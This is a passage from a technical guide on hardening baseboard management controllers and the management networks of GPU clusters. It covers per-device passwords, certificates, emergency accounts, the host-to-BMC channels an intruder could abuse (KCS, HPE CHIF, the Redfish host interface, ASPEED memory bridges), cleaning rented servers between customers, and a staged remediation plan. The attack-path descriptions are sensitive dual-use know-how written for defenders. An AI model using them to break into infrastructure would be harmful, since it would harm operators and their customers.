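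| Account | Redfish role | Who can get the password | IPMI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Operator | Head node or Redfish proxy | Only if the cluster software needs it |
| Monitoring | ReadOnly | Sensor collector | Off |
| People | Administrator | The access system, for an approved session | Off |
| Emergency | Administrator | Two authorised people together | Off |

Many BMCs have too few account slots to give every administrator a personal account. The access system can instead log administrators in to the shared "people" account without showing them the password. The jump host's records then show which administrator used the account.

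Turning off IPMI matters even for accounts with few privileges. In Moore's survey of IPMI commands, 19 of 22 product entries listed access to the host's serial console as available at the lowest account level. Six vendors' firmware listed a command for writing to the host processor's registers as available to ordinary users. A device may enforce stricter levels than those listed, but a monitoring account that is read-only in Redfish may still have much more power over IPMI.

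Usernames are harder to change than passwords. NVIDIA's *Changing the BMC Login* recommends disabling the default username on DGX servers and creating a unique one. For GB200 trays, however, NVIDIA tells installers to create an account named "admin" if one doesn't exist. An operator should use a random username on each device where the software allows it, as Moore recommends, but a random password is far more important.

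### Central logins

Many BMCs and switches can check logins with a central server through LDAP or RADIUS. LDAP is a protocol for searching a directory of accounts, and RADIUS lets a device send a login request to a server, which accepts or rejects it. With either protocol, staff don't have to delete an account from every device when someone leaves.

Central login adds a new secret to each device, though. An LDAP client often stores a password for searching the directory, and RADIUS uses a secret shared between the device and the server. If every BMC has the same secret, an intruder can read it from any of them. Each device should have its own secret where possible, and an LDAP search account should be able to read only the records it needs. A compromised BMC may also capture the passwords that administrators type into its login page.

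Central login doesn't remove the need for a vault, because administrators still need a local account when devices can't reach the central server. It also doesn't replace IPMI passwords.

For BMCs, central login usually works better on the jump host, with the access system using each BMC's local account. The firewall can then keep blocking BMCs from connecting to a directory. Central login is more useful on switches, where administrators often work directly and need different permissions. The switches should connect to a login server in the management network over an encrypted protocol, such as LDAP or RADIUS over TLS.

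### A certificate for each device

Each BMC should generate its own private key and send a certificate request to the operator's internal certificate authority. The authority signs a certificate for that BMC's name or address, and the operator installs it. Head nodes must reject any certificate that has the wrong name or comes from another authority. Many scripts turn this check off because factory certificates fail it, so they send the password to whatever device answers.

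The first connection needs another proof of identity, because the BMC doesn't yet have a trusted certificate. NICo accepts only machines on a prepared list and compares the chassis serial number with the BMC's hardware address. This catches cabling and inventory mistakes, but an impostor could copy both values. Installing the first certificate on an isolated staging network reduces that risk.

Staff should renew certificates well before they expire. NVIDIA lists a fault in NICo 2.1 that prevents it from automatically replacing an expired NVLink switch certificate. The software has to inspect the old certificate over an encrypted connection, but can't establish one. A BMC with the wrong time can also reject a valid certificate, which is another reason for the management network to have its own time server.

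### Emergency accounts

Each device needs one local emergency account with its own random password. Staff should keep encrypted copies of these passwords offline in two places, and require two people to open a copy. Each login to an emergency account should trigger an alert, and software should change the password afterwards.

The offline copy has to stay current, so operators can rotate emergency passwords on a fixed date, separately from everyday accounts, and replace both copies the same day. The vault shouldn't run only on the cluster whose passwords it holds, because staff might then need a BMC password to repair the servers that store it. Microsoft rotates BMC passwords and emergency console credentials and saves both in the customer's own vault. Its support staff can't retrieve them, so a customer without a vault can't get them.

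A person standing at a GB200 tray can also get into its BMC by holding a button on the chassis for 30 seconds, which NVIDIA says restores the default password. Holding it for 60 seconds resets all the BMC's settings, removes the other accounts and erases the logs. Staff can therefore recover a tray without a fleet-wide emergency password, but an intruder in the data hall could use the same button. Locked racks and a separate log server reduce this risk.

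Resets can also happen by accident. An HPE advisory listed on BugZero describes a fault that could return iLO 5 and iLO 6 controllers to factory defaults, apparently when a restart interrupted an internal backup. A daily check should confirm that each device accepts its password from the vault and rejects its factory password.

### Switches, PDUs and console servers

Rotation tools often cover only part of a cluster. NICo 2.1 can rotate passwords on NVLink switches as well as BMCs, and Microsoft's network tool can include an Opengear console server. Neither covers every PDU, storage controller or InfiniBand switch an operator might buy. Google Cloud's *Configure secret rotations*, written for an appliance that runs without an internet connection, has separate procedures for iLO passwords, chassis credentials and BMC certificates.

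The operator should compare the vault's list of devices with the cable list and the addresses in use on the management network. Any device missing from the vault probably has a default password or one that only a few people know. If no tool supports a PDU, staff can script password changes through its SSH or web interface, or change the password by hand on a schedule.

PDUs often have several credentials. Staff may change the web password but forget the SNMP community string or the SNMPv3 account, which has one secret for authentication and often another for encryption. A console server needs its own password, and so does each device behind it. Otherwise, anyone who gets into the console server can use those devices without logging in again.

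Some switches lose password changes when they restart. SKAO's *Out-of-band management credentials* describes an Edge-Core switch whose BMC discards most changes at every reboot, so the radio observatory's staff set the switch's password with a script that runs at startup. A password rotation tool that changed only the running system would appear to work until the next restart, so operators should restart one device of each model when testing.

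### Repair, resale and disposal

Used equipment can carry passwords from one owner to another. HPE's instructions for its Cray systems cover replacement hardware that arrives with "a different system's default password". If the operator of that other system uses the same password throughout its cluster, reusing the hardware elsewhere exposes that entire cluster.

Before a working device leaves the site, staff should:

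- remove it from the central login server and revoke its certificates;
- change its passwords to random values that they use nowhere else;
- perform a factory reset, then check that accounts, directory settings, SNMP credentials and certificates have gone;
- delete its entry from the automation software, so that the software doesn't send credentials to it later.

A factory reset may not overwrite every old password stored in flash memory. Changing the passwords first makes any remaining copies less useful.

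Staff can't erase a broken device that won't start. If its passwords were unique, staff can delete them from the vault and revoke the device's certificates. If it shared a password with the fleet, staff have to destroy its flash memory or change the password on every device that uses it.

Buyers of used servers should change the BMC password before connecting the BMC to the main management network. On Supermicro systems, *BMC FW default password V4* specifies that the factory password stays in dedicated flash memory and returns after a reset, and a previous owner may have photographed the sticker that shows it. A reset also doesn't show that the firmware is genuine, so staff should reinstall it from a trusted image, preferably with a hardware programmer if they suspect tampering.

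## Can someone who controls a server get into the management network from it?

On many servers, they can. Wires on the motherboard connect each server to its own BMC, and the BMC is on the management network. An intruder with administrator rights on the host may therefore be able to take over the BMC and attack other devices from there. A firewall can't stop the takeover of the BMC because that traffic never leaves the server. In 2018, *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* concluded that in most deployments such an intruder could compromise even a fully patched BMC without a password. Operators can now close most of the channels between the host and the BMC, but some are still open by default.

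### From one server to its neighbours

The table follows an intruder from one GPU server to another.

| Step | How it happens | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Become administrator on the host | A software flaw, a stolen password or a rented server | Prompt updates and limited user accounts; nothing on a rented bare-metal server |
| Move from the host to its BMC | An internal channel that needs no password, or a flaw in the BMC's web server | Turning off the host channels; current BMC firmware |
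| Run code on that BMC | A firmware flaw or an altered firmware image | Firmware that checks signatures correctly |
| Move to other BMCs | A shared password, or a flaw that needs no login | Port isolation, firewall rules and a different password on each device |
| Take over the servers behind them | Boot media, firmware or memory access | Several protections on the host, each only in part |

A BMC account alone usually isn't enough to attack other machines on the management network. It gives control of the server, which the intruder already has. To send packets of their choice into the network, they generally have to run their own code on the BMC. Most of the flaws in Moore's audit require a BMC login, but that offers little protection here because the intruder can often create an account from the host.

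Port isolation is the most dependable of these controls because it still works after an attacker has taken over a BMC. It matters even more where NVIDIA's NICo software has set the same password on every host BMC.

People who run ordinary jobs on a shared cluster shouldn't have administrator rights on the host, so they would have to gain them first. A privileged container usually removes that obstacle because it can use the host's devices. Eclypsium warns that an attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine could compromise the server's firmware, and through it the other customers on the same machine.

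### The IPMI system interface

The host can also send IPMI commands to the BMC from inside the server, through the system interface. This interface is usually KCS ("keyboard controller style"). The host writes a command to a small register one byte at a time, and the BMC reads it and returns the answer the same way.

An IPMI command sent over the network normally belongs to a session that began with a login. The system interface has no sessions, so the BMC has no user to check. According to Moore, OpenBMC gives every command on this channel Administrator rights. Anyone with administrator rights on the host can therefore add a BMC account or change the password of an existing one. This is reasonable if the BMC manages only that server and connects to nothing else, but not if it shares a network with thousands of others.

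Lenovo's *IPMI over Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Access* describes three settings for the KCS channel: on, off, and off except for a few minutes during firmware updates. Lenovo strongly recommends turning the channel off if no software on the server needs it. The third setting is a compromise, since an intruder already on the host could wait for an update and use the channel then.

Another compromise is OpenBMC's optional filter, which permits only listed commands on this channel. A manufacturer could use it to let the host read temperatures but not change accounts.

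Moore also suggests blocking the drivers that the host uses for these channels. This adds a useful second layer of defense on an operator's own servers, but an intruder with full administrator rights can often load the driver again. On a rented server, the customer chooses the operating system, so the operator has to block the channels with a setting in the BMC.

### HPE's host channel

HPE's controllers have their own internal channel, CHIF. Moore found that in iLO 4 firmware, a program with administrator rights on the host could use CHIF to manage the controller through Redfish without logging in.

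HPE documents this as the default for iLO 5 and iLO 6 in the "Production" security state. Operators can require a login by changing the `RequireHostAuthentication` setting. The stricter FIPS state always requires one.

HPE removed CHIF from iLO 7. Host software now connects through a virtual network card and must always log in. But Kallur, writing for HPE's developers, recommends creating an "application account" that lets HPE's management tool log in without someone entering a password each time. An intruder with administrator rights on the host could probably use that account too, so it is a poor choice on servers with untrusted users.

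### The Redfish host interface

Redfish normally requires a login, even from the server's own operating system. DMTF's *Redfish Local Host Authentication Security Options WIP* (2020) explains that this made many operators reluctant to adopt Redfish, because they relied on older tools that needed no BMC password on the local machine.

With DMTF's Redfish host interface, the BMC can appear to the host as a USB network card, according to TianoCore, the open-source project behind much of today's server firmware. The host and BMC communicate over a link-local network, which uses addresses beginning with 169.254 and whose traffic routers don't forward. In an example from Thomas-Krenn's *Redfish Host Interface*, the host is 169.254.0.18 and the BMC is 169.254.0.17. Other computers can't normally use this link, but its traffic bypasses every switch and firewall the operator has configured.

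The BMC can create an account for the host so that staff don't have to enter a password. DMTF's *Redfish Host Interface Specification* includes a way to deliver the login details through UEFI variables, which are settings that the host's firmware shares with the operating system. Lenovo's *GET* reference lists this account's role on Lenovo servers as Administrator.

Lenovo has an option that stops the automatic account from managing users, restoring factory settings, or backing up and restoring the BMC's configuration. The listed restrictions don't include firmware updates. Lenovo's *PATCH* reference describes how to turn off the account or the whole interface.

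Turning off the whole interface is safer than requiring a login, because a login doesn't protect against flaws that can be exploited without one. For example, the 2018 white paper describes a flaw in Dell's iDRAC that attackers could exploit from either the network or the host without a password. If an operator had blocked the network route, an attacker on the host could still have used the flaw.

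### The ASPEED memory bridges

ASPEED makes the BMC chips in many servers. Two of its older models, the AST2400 and AST2500, contain hardware bridges that let the host read and write the BMC's memory. As Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues (2019) explain in *CVE-2019-6260*, ASPEED included the bridges so that developers could recover a broken BMC or use a board without BMC firmware. But several bridges were enabled after a cold start, and much of the firmware left them enabled.

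In this attack, the host writes to an address and the hardware changes the BMC's memory, without any command that the BMC could reject. From the host, the researchers could copy or replace the BMC's firmware while it was running, or change its administrator password in memory. They could also stop the BMC's processor until someone cut the mains power. The flaw affected firmware from OpenBMC, AMI and Supermicro.

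Closing the bridges takes some care:

- On one bridge, the obvious setting blocks writes but not reads. Blocking reads as well means turning off a group of functions that the host uses to configure serial ports and wake-up events.
- Another bridge uses the BMC's DMA engine, which copies memory without involving the processor. ASPEED's sample startup code limited it to graphics memory on the AST2500 but not on the AST2400.
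- A debugging interface works only through a physical serial port, so the host can't use it. If someone connects that port to a console server, though, an attacker may be able to reach the BMC's memory over the network.
- One type of BMC restart briefly reopens the bridges, and the host can usually trigger a restart over IPMI. The researchers considered this low risk because manufacturers were unlikely to use that type.

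The fix can require updates to both the BMC's firmware and the host's. Chamorro and Weekly report that Cloudflare found vulnerable firmware on some of its Quanta servers but not on others, so operators should check firmware versions, not just server models. Jeffery and colleagues didn't investigate other chips, so operators of newer GPU trays should ask the manufacturer whether the BMC has similar bridges and whether its firmware closes them.

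### What operators lose by closing these channels

| Channel | How to close or restrict it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| IPMI system interface | A BMC setting or command filter | Local IPMI tools stop working, including Lenovo's XClarity Essentials |
| CHIF on iLO 5 and 6 | Require a login | Local HPE tools need a password |
| Redfish host interface | Turn off the interface or its automatic account | Staff can't configure the BMC from the host, or need a password to do so |
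| ASPEED bridges | Firmware updates | The host may lose control of some serial ports and wake-up settings |

Large GPU clusters can usually accept these drawbacks, because their management software already works over the out-of-band network. NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* states that NICo never relies on reports from the host for security decisions. Operators should test one server of each model first, since a monitoring program or firmware updater may depend on a forgotten channel.

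Cloudflare keeps some local access for updates, logging and monitoring, and limits which applications can use it. This is sensible for a company that runs its own software on its own servers, but less so if customers have administrator rights, because they may be able to remove limits that the host's operating system enforces.

### Paths through the DPU and other components

A BlueField DPU has an internal channel called RShim, which gives the host access to the card's processor. NVIDIA's *NIC Mode Installation* explains that new cards are configured to treat the host as trusted, and describes turning off RShim as optional. An intruder who used RShim to take over the card's Arm processor could enter the management network through the card's own port, unless the card's three-port switch reserves that port for the BMC.

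NVIDIA's Redfish settings for BlueField can turn off RShim and prevent the host from taking control of a BlueField card's network port. NVIDIA also describes a "zero trust" arrangement for bare-metal servers, in which operators manage the card through its BMC and the card acts as a barrier between the host and the data centre's network. NVIDIA says a newer design called Astra, for BlueField-4, extends this control to the network cards that carry traffic between GPUs.

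These arrangements control the host's network traffic. They don't block KCS or the USB link to the host's BMC, so an operator has to close those separately.

Moore describes another route that starts in a component. Network cards, power supplies and the GPU board can share an internal bus with the BMC, which queries each part for a description. The bus has no authentication, and some BMC firmware handles malformed replies badly. A counterfeit part or a network card with altered firmware could therefore attack the BMC even if every host channel were off. Operators can reduce this risk by buying from known suppliers, allowing only signed firmware on components and keeping the BMC up to date.

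### From the BMC back to the host

An intruder can take over many hosts using only virtual boot media and the remote keyboard. Moore found that the BMC on Dell servers also supplies virtual disks containing code that the host runs before its operating system starts. Dell designed this feature for maintenance, but an intruder who controls the BMC may be able to use it.

Access to a running host's memory depends more on the hardware. On HPE's iLO 4, the window onto host memory is 16 megabytes. Moore describes a harder process on Supermicro servers with ASPEED chips, where an attacker must first clear the chip's protection settings, give the BMC control of the PCIe bus and restart the host. He considers it harder still on a recent Supermicro model with the AST2600. It is still unknown whether GB200 and GB300 trays allow such access.

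Several protections on the host can limit what an intruder gets:

| Protection | What it can prevent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can access | The BMC reading most host memory over PCIe | Starting another system, or changing the settings that turn the limits on |
| Secure Boot | Starting unsigned software | Starting a signed system from virtual media, or turning Secure Boot off |
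| UEFI password | Changing firmware settings through the remote screen | Writing directly to the host's firmware chip |
| Disk encryption | Reading the disks from another system | Reading keys or data from a running host's memory |
| Confidential computing | Reading a protected virtual machine's memory | Turning the server off, or exploiting flaws in the software inside the virtual machine |

An IOMMU helps only if the host's firmware and operating system turn it on and configure it strictly. Moore warns that the BMC may still be able to reach memory that a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, has opened to devices.

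A UEFI password is also a partial defence. NVIDIA's security testers noted that it would stop someone from turning off Secure Boot through the BMC's remote screen, but it doesn't prevent direct writes to the firmware chip.

Disk encryption works best when a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) releases the key only if the server has booted the expected software. If the server unlocks its disks no matter what software it boots, an intruder can boot a different operating system and read them.

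Confidential computing offers the strongest protection for model weights. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory, and a supported GPU extends this protection to its work for that machine. The virtual machine must pass attestation, a check of signed measurements that show which hardware and software are running, before it receives the key to the weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes a test that the key service releases a key after attestation succeeds. If a BMC changed the virtual machine's software, attestation should fail, and if it read the virtual machine's memory, it should get only encrypted data.

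Attestation has to cover both the processor and the GPU. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, GPU attestation covers the GPU's firmware and fuses but not the driver in the operating system. The processor's attestation therefore has to cover the driver. Confidential computing doesn't protect the management network, so operators who use it still need to isolate that network.

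### When the customer has administrator rights

NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* describes bare-metal rental as the best but most expensive way to separate customers' work on a server. Part of the expense comes from the cleaning needed between customers. The paper recommends virtual machines for most needs. Bare metal is riskier for the management network, because the customer starts with the rights an intruder would otherwise have to gain.

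Eclypsium tested one consequence on IBM's SoftLayer cloud, in research published as Cloudborne in February 2019. The researchers rented a Supermicro server, changed one bit in a comment inside the BMC's firmware, and installed the altered image. They also added a BMC account, then returned the server. They rented more servers from a different customer account until they got the same machine back, which they recognised by its serial number.

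IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware. The BMC's logs and root password hadn't changed either. The altered bit was harmless, and Eclypsium didn't report finding a real implant. But the test showed that one customer could have left malicious firmware for the next.

Eclypsium first reported the problem to IBM in September 2018. IBM rated it as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. By the time of publication, IBM appeared to be fixing it. Eclypsium stressed that the problem wasn't limited to IBM, and other operators had noticed it. In an undated message to the OpenStack mailing list, *[ironic] Securing physical hosts in hostile environments*, a public cloud operator reported finding no proper way to reset BMC settings between users. Resetting them usually meant opening the server and shorting a jumper on the board.

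Moore reported in 2026 that bare-metal providers turn off KCS, but he didn't name them or say how many do. Bill Demirkapi's demonstration on rented GPU servers a year earlier suggests that not every provider had closed every route. A customer or auditor should ask which channels are off on the exact server model and how the provider tests that they are off.

### What NVIDIA's software locks

NVIDIA designed NICo for this kind of rental. An early-2026 NVIDIA manual lists NICo's principles, starting with "The machine is untrustworthy". According to NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, NICo turns off communication from the host to its BMC and locks the UEFI settings before a customer gets the server. NVIDIA's software guide for cloud providers also lists this lockdown and the cleaning between customers among NICo's functions.

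How much NICo can restrict a host's access to the BMC depends on the server. The early-2026 manual concluded that customers effectively couldn't reach the BMC. NVIDIA's *FAQs* now say only that NICo restricts the host's access where the server supports controls such as Dell's lockdown mode or disabling KCS.

On servers that have no DPU, or that use it as an ordinary network card, NICo allows the BMC and the customer's operating system to share a subnet. If they do, the operator has to separate them with access lists, private VLANs or something similar. A dedicated out-of-band network, which NVIDIA recommends, avoids the shared subnet.

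Customers sometimes need a console to repair a server that won't start. NICo provides one through a separate service that checks whether the customer is currently renting the server, so the customer never has to log in to the BMC.

### Cleaning a server between customers

When a customer returns a server, NICo boots it from a NICo system image and moves it off the customer's network. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes the next steps as erasing the disks, cleaning up the InfiniBand devices and checking the hardware inventory. If an NVMe disk can't be erased, the server stays out of use.

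NICo checks that a firmware variable is set to request a memory overwrite, but this doesn't confirm that the memory is empty. *Key Capabilities* also lists erasing GPU memory, but the cleanup report has no separate result for it. An operator whose customers load valuable weights should find out when the GPU memory is erased and how to confirm it.

By default, NICo checks the BMC less thoroughly than the disks. It compares firmware versions with the site's standard, but an implant like iLOBleed can fake the reported versions. Reinstalling all the firmware is an optional manual step. Attestation is off by default, and operators can run it in a permissive mode, in which site policy determines how to use the results.

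NICo's attestation relies on measured boot, in which the server records a hash of each piece of software as it boots, and the TPM signs the results. This can reveal changes to the host's firmware, but it normally doesn't cover the BMC's firmware, which needs its own check.

Some NVIDIA hardware can let an operator check the BMC's firmware. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* describes separate root-of-trust chips that measure the firmware of the BMC and other components in a switch tray, then sign the results. The operator compares the signed result with a reference value that NVIDIA publishes. The request passes through the BMC, but a compromised BMC shouldn't be able to forge the signature, and including a fresh random number in the request stops it from replaying an old answer.

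NVIDIA documents a similar process for BlueField cards, using a root of trust built into the card. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists a root-of-trust component for the BMC in the DGX B300. Operators should confirm that their server model can provide signed BMC measurements, because having the component doesn't mean that the management software checks them.

Attestation has limits even when it works. A genuine but vulnerable firmware version passes if the operator still accepts it. A measurement of the firmware image also doesn't show what an intruder has changed in the BMC's working memory, or which accounts and settings they have added. A careful provider would therefore do the following between customers:

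- disconnect the server's mains power for long enough to clear the BMC's working memory;
- check signed measurements of the host, BMC and DPU firmware, and keep the server out of use if any are wrong;
- save the BMC's logs, then clear them and restore its settings and accounts from a known configuration;
- change the BMC and DPU passwords, even if nobody suspects a break-in;
- start a test system on the host and confirm that it can't reach the BMC through KCS, the 169.254 link or the production network.

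If a server can't provide signed measurements of its BMC, the provider can reinstall the firmware with a hardware programmer, which writes to the flash chip without relying on the BMC. This is too slow to do after every short rental, so these servers are better suited to long contracts, virtual machines or the provider's own work.

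## In what order should an existing cluster be fixed?

An operator can rarely shut down a working GPU cluster to rebuild its management network, so the repairs have to fit around running jobs. A sensible order is to find every device, block internet and office access, replace shared passwords, correct port modes, move racks to new segments, tighten the firewall rules and then turn off unused protocols. Published priority lists use other orders, mostly because they were written for different situations.

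One team should own the work from the start. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) recommends clear ownership of BMC security, which the infrastructure and security teams can otherwise each leave to the other.

### Finding every device

No single record covers every management interface, so staff have to compare several:

| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
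|---|---|---|
| Purchase records and cable lists | Devices that should exist | Anything a technician added later |
| Switch address tables | Each hardware address and the port it uses | Devices that haven't sent traffic recently |
| DHCP leases | Devices that asked for an address, and on which network | Devices with static addresses |
| Network scans | Devices that answer, and the services they offer | Devices that ignore the scanner or use unusual ports |

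Operators can match these records by hardware address. Suppose the purchase records for a 127-server cluster list 127 server BMCs. The management switches show 121 of their hardware addresses, and the production switches show four more. Those four BMCs have probably moved to shared ports. The remaining two may be unplugged, broken or not sending traffic, and someone needs to check them in person.

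The list also has to include the BlueField DPUs' BMCs, which have what NVIDIA calls a "global default password".

Unused BMCs belong on the list too. The University of Edinburgh requires people who keep machines in its self-managed server rooms to configure the BMC even if they don't plan to use it. They must change its passwords and either disable its networking or stop it from requesting an address by DHCP. SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* quotes similar advice from the two agencies: "Treat an unused BMC as if it may one day be activated."

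### Why one scan isn't enough

A scan finds only the devices that its starting point can reach. If a BMC has moved to the training network and taken a private address there, a scan from the internet can't reach it, and a scan of the management network covers the wrong addresses. Staff should therefore scan from four places:

- the internet, covering every public address range the company uses;
- an ordinary office computer;
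- a GPU server on the training network;
- a machine on the management network that the firewall allows to reach every zone.

The office scan matters even if the internet scan finds nothing. ServeTheHome warns that BMCs on a company's general private network are still open to attack from users' computers and shop tills.

Scanning doesn't work well for IPv6, because a single subnet normally has 2^64 addresses. A better place to look is the routers' neighbour tables, which list the IPv6 devices each router has recently exchanged traffic with.

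Shadowserver's public dashboard of exposed IPMI devices is a useful outside check between scans. It can't replace the operator's own internet scan, which should also cover Redfish, SSH and SNMP.

### What OOBscan checks

OOBscan is the free, open-source scanner that Moore used for the 2026 exposure figures. It recognises 95 products from 61 vendors and has 116 checks for exposed services, weak passwords and known flaws. It covers console servers, PDUs and IP KVMs as well as BMCs.

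OOBscan reads an identifier that many BMCs expose before login. The identifier contains the service tag on Dell servers, the serial number on HPE servers, and a hardware address on Supermicro servers. Staff can therefore match many scan results to purchase records without logging in.

The tool spends at most four minutes on a device. Scanning the 5,824 interfaces in 64 GB200 racks would take up to 16 days one at a time, or up to about four hours if it scans 100 at once.

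Moore designed OOBscan to be safe on working equipment. Its probes are read-only, and it has no destructive checks. It runs a manufacturer's checks only on that manufacturer's devices. Six slow or intrusive checks are off by default, including one that can take over an hour per device. When a BMC returns a code derived from a password, OOBscan tests guesses against that code on the scanning machine, so failed guesses can't lock the account.

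If a device doesn't return a code, the scanner may try up to six logins. Two scans close together could reach the 10 failures that lock an account on a BlueField card. A single setting turns off all login attempts, and operators should use it for the first scan. They should also scan one device of each model before the rest, since old firmware can crash on unexpected traffic.

The OOBscan scanner can miss some devices. It tries only 63 ports by default, so it may not find a BMC whose services use unusual port numbers. Microway's *IPMI Security for Datacenters and Compute Clusters*, adapted from Supermicro's advice, suggests moving BMC services to such ports, though this hardly slows an attacker who scans every port. OOBscan also skips suspected decoys, and a real console server could have enough open ports to look like one, so staff should check every suspected decoy by hand.

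Operators should protect OOBscan's results as carefully as passwords, because they contain captured password codes and a list of each device's weaknesses. OOBscan also includes exploitation tools, which staff don't need for an inventory.

### Four priority lists

The NSA and CISA published *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers* in June 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NSA Publish BMC Hardening Guidelines* lists its eight actions:

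1. Protect BMC credentials.
2. Put BMCs on a separate VLAN.
3. Harden their configuration.
4. Check regularly for updates.
5. Monitor BMC integrity.
6. Move sensitive work to hardened devices.
7. Scan the firmware periodically.
8. Treat unused BMCs as a risk.

The table compares where this guide and three other lists place the main measures. A dash means the list has no separate item for that measure.

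| Measure | NSA and CISA, 2023 | Supermicro, adapted by Microway | Lava, 2026 | Moore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block or limit internet access | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Replace default or shared passwords | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Turn off IPMI or its weakest modes | – | – | 3 | 1 and 4 |
| Close the host's channel to its BMC | – | – | – | 2 |
| Use a separate network or VLAN | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Use a dedicated port | – | 4 | – | 6 |
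| Update firmware | 4 | 10 | – | – |
| Monitor BMCs or their traffic | 5 | 9 | – | – |

Only Moore's list is explicitly in order of priority. The Lava column follows Help Net Security, but Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* puts isolation before turning off old IPMI modes, so the order of those two steps probably isn't deliberate.

The differences mostly reflect the problem each author was trying to fix. Lava had studied BMCs that answered IPMI requests from outside the network, so closing that port at the network edge was the obvious first step. Supermicro's advice is about setting up servers and starts with the network they will join. The NSA and CISA wrote for all organisations that manage servers, and their guide covers more than network settings. For example, it advises moving sensitive work to machines that can check their own BMC firmware.

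Moore's team looked for flaws in the BMCs themselves, and the list starts with settings that remove the most vulnerable services. The first item, turning IPMI off, is almost the same as the fourth, using only Redfish. A VLAN for each device comes fifth and a dedicated port sixth, perhaps because they require changes to switches and cables. Moore still gives strong reasons for both. Separate VLANs stop an intruder from moving between BMCs, and a dedicated port prevents "surprise public IPMI".

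Moore's list also leaves out firmware updates, possibly because many of the new flaws had no patch at the time. runZero separately recommends a formal patching process and closer monitoring of the remaining management paths.

For a cluster that is already exposed, blocking access should come first. One firewall rule can protect thousands of devices within minutes, even from unknown flaws in Redfish. Turning off IPMI requires a change on every device, leaves Redfish exposed and may break the software that restarts servers. Moore's order works better for a cluster that outsiders already can't reach and whose software doesn't need IPMI.

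Turning off only the oldest IPMI modes has limited benefit. In runZero's internal sample, 36.3 percent of devices supported IPMI 1.5, but only 1.2 percent completed a login with cipher suite 0. In the same sample, 47.4 percent returned a password-derived code, and most of those would still do so with these modes off.

### Before the first change

Before changing any settings, the operator needs a tested way into the cluster that doesn't depend on them. That means a working jump host, console access to the management switches and someone who can get to the racks. Staff should also save the switch and firewall configurations and record each BMC's IP address, MAC address and port mode.

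Operators should try every stage on one rack first. They should always leave the two head nodes' BMCs until last and change them on different days, so that they can still rescue one head node if the other's BMC becomes unreachable.

### Stage 1: Block the internet and the office

On the day they discover the exposure, the operator should block all traffic between the internet and management addresses, in both directions and on every port. Some firewalls leave existing connections open after a rule changes, so staff also need to close those.

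A BMC that shares a network port with its server may be exposed to the internet through the server's cable. Unplugging the cable would disconnect the server too, but the BMC has its own hardware address, so the switch can block the BMC and leave the server online. Caltech's *IPMI Information* suggests this for devices on which IPMI can't be turned off. In Caltech's version, the block is at the building's switch, so computers on the local network can still connect to the BMC.

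Restricting office access can take a few days longer. Staff should log who connects to the BMCs, move those people to the jump host and then block everyone else. The main risk is cutting off something nobody remembered, such as a monitoring server or the facilities team's power dashboard. If that happens, staff can add an exception for that one computer and the devices it needs, which is much safer than removing the whole rule. Automatic rollback protects against a mistake that locks out the administrators.

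An attacker may already have found any BMC that was exposed to the internet. Before changing its settings, staff should save its logs and list of accounts. They should then reinstall its firmware by a method that doesn't rely on the BMC, because an implant can fake an update.

### Stage 2: Replace shared passwords

Staff should give each device its own random password, following the rotation steps described earlier. They should start with a few devices of each model, then work through the groups that share a password. Until they finish a group, an intruder who knows the old password can still use it on the group's remaining devices.

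An operator is most likely to lose access because the cluster software keeps using the old password. If the software can store only one password for a whole group, the operator can set a new random one for the group as a temporary measure. This shuts out anyone who knew the old password, but the whole group is still exposed if the new one leaks.

If a new password fails, staff can try the previous one from the vault. On many servers, an administrator on the host can also reset the BMC's password through the internal IPMI channel. This is a good reason to leave that channel open until stage 6, even though Moore ranks closing it second. However, an intruder on the host can use it too. On rented bare-metal servers that risk is too great, so the operator should close the channel before the next customer arrives.

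### Stage 3: Fix the port modes

Every server BMC should use its dedicated port, with failover off. If the management cable is missing or dead, making this change disconnects the BMC immediately. Staff should first confirm that the cable has a working link at both ends, then change one server per rack before doing the others.

A BMC that has been using its server's network may also have a static IP address from that network, which won't work on the management network. The easiest solution is to reserve an IP address for the BMC's MAC address on the management network's DHCP server, then switch the BMC to DHCP just before changing the port mode. Staff can return the BMC to static addressing after stage 4.

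If the BMC doesn't reappear, an administrator can usually restore the old port mode from the host. If that fails, someone has to visit the server. The change has worked when the BMC's hardware address appears on the right management switch port and no longer appears on the production switches.

### Stage 4: Move one rack at a time

The operator builds the new switches, firewall and segments alongside the old network, then moves each rack to the new network. The firewall has to let the head nodes reach both networks during the move. At two racks a night, moving the 127-server cluster's 32 racks would take 16 nights.

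Moving a dedicated BMC port doesn't interrupt the server's jobs. But monitoring software may mark the server as failed and take it out of service or restart it, so staff should pause those automatic actions for the rack. The management ports on NVLink switches are safer to move when the rack is idle, because the cluster software may depend on them during a job.

For each rack, staff should:

1. prepare the new addresses and firewall rules;
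2. move one BMC and test its console, sensors and power control, restarting the server only if it is idle;
3. move the other devices and turn on port isolation;
4. compare the devices that answer with the inventory.

Lost access is usually caused by a wrong address or a missing firewall rule. To undo the move, staff return the switch ports to the old VLAN and restore the old addresses. If a device already has its new address, staff can reach it from a temporary computer on the same segment, using an address from the new range. The old VLAN should stay in place until every rack has moved and a week has passed without unexplained traffic on it.

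The racks need port isolation when they move. Vertiv warns that without it, one compromised server could still expose the whole BMC network.

### Stage 5: Tighten the rules from observed traffic

The new firewall can start with slightly loose rules inside the management network, while blocking the internet, the office and all traffic between BMCs. It should log every connection. After about a month, staff can compare the log with the list of flows the cluster is supposed to need.

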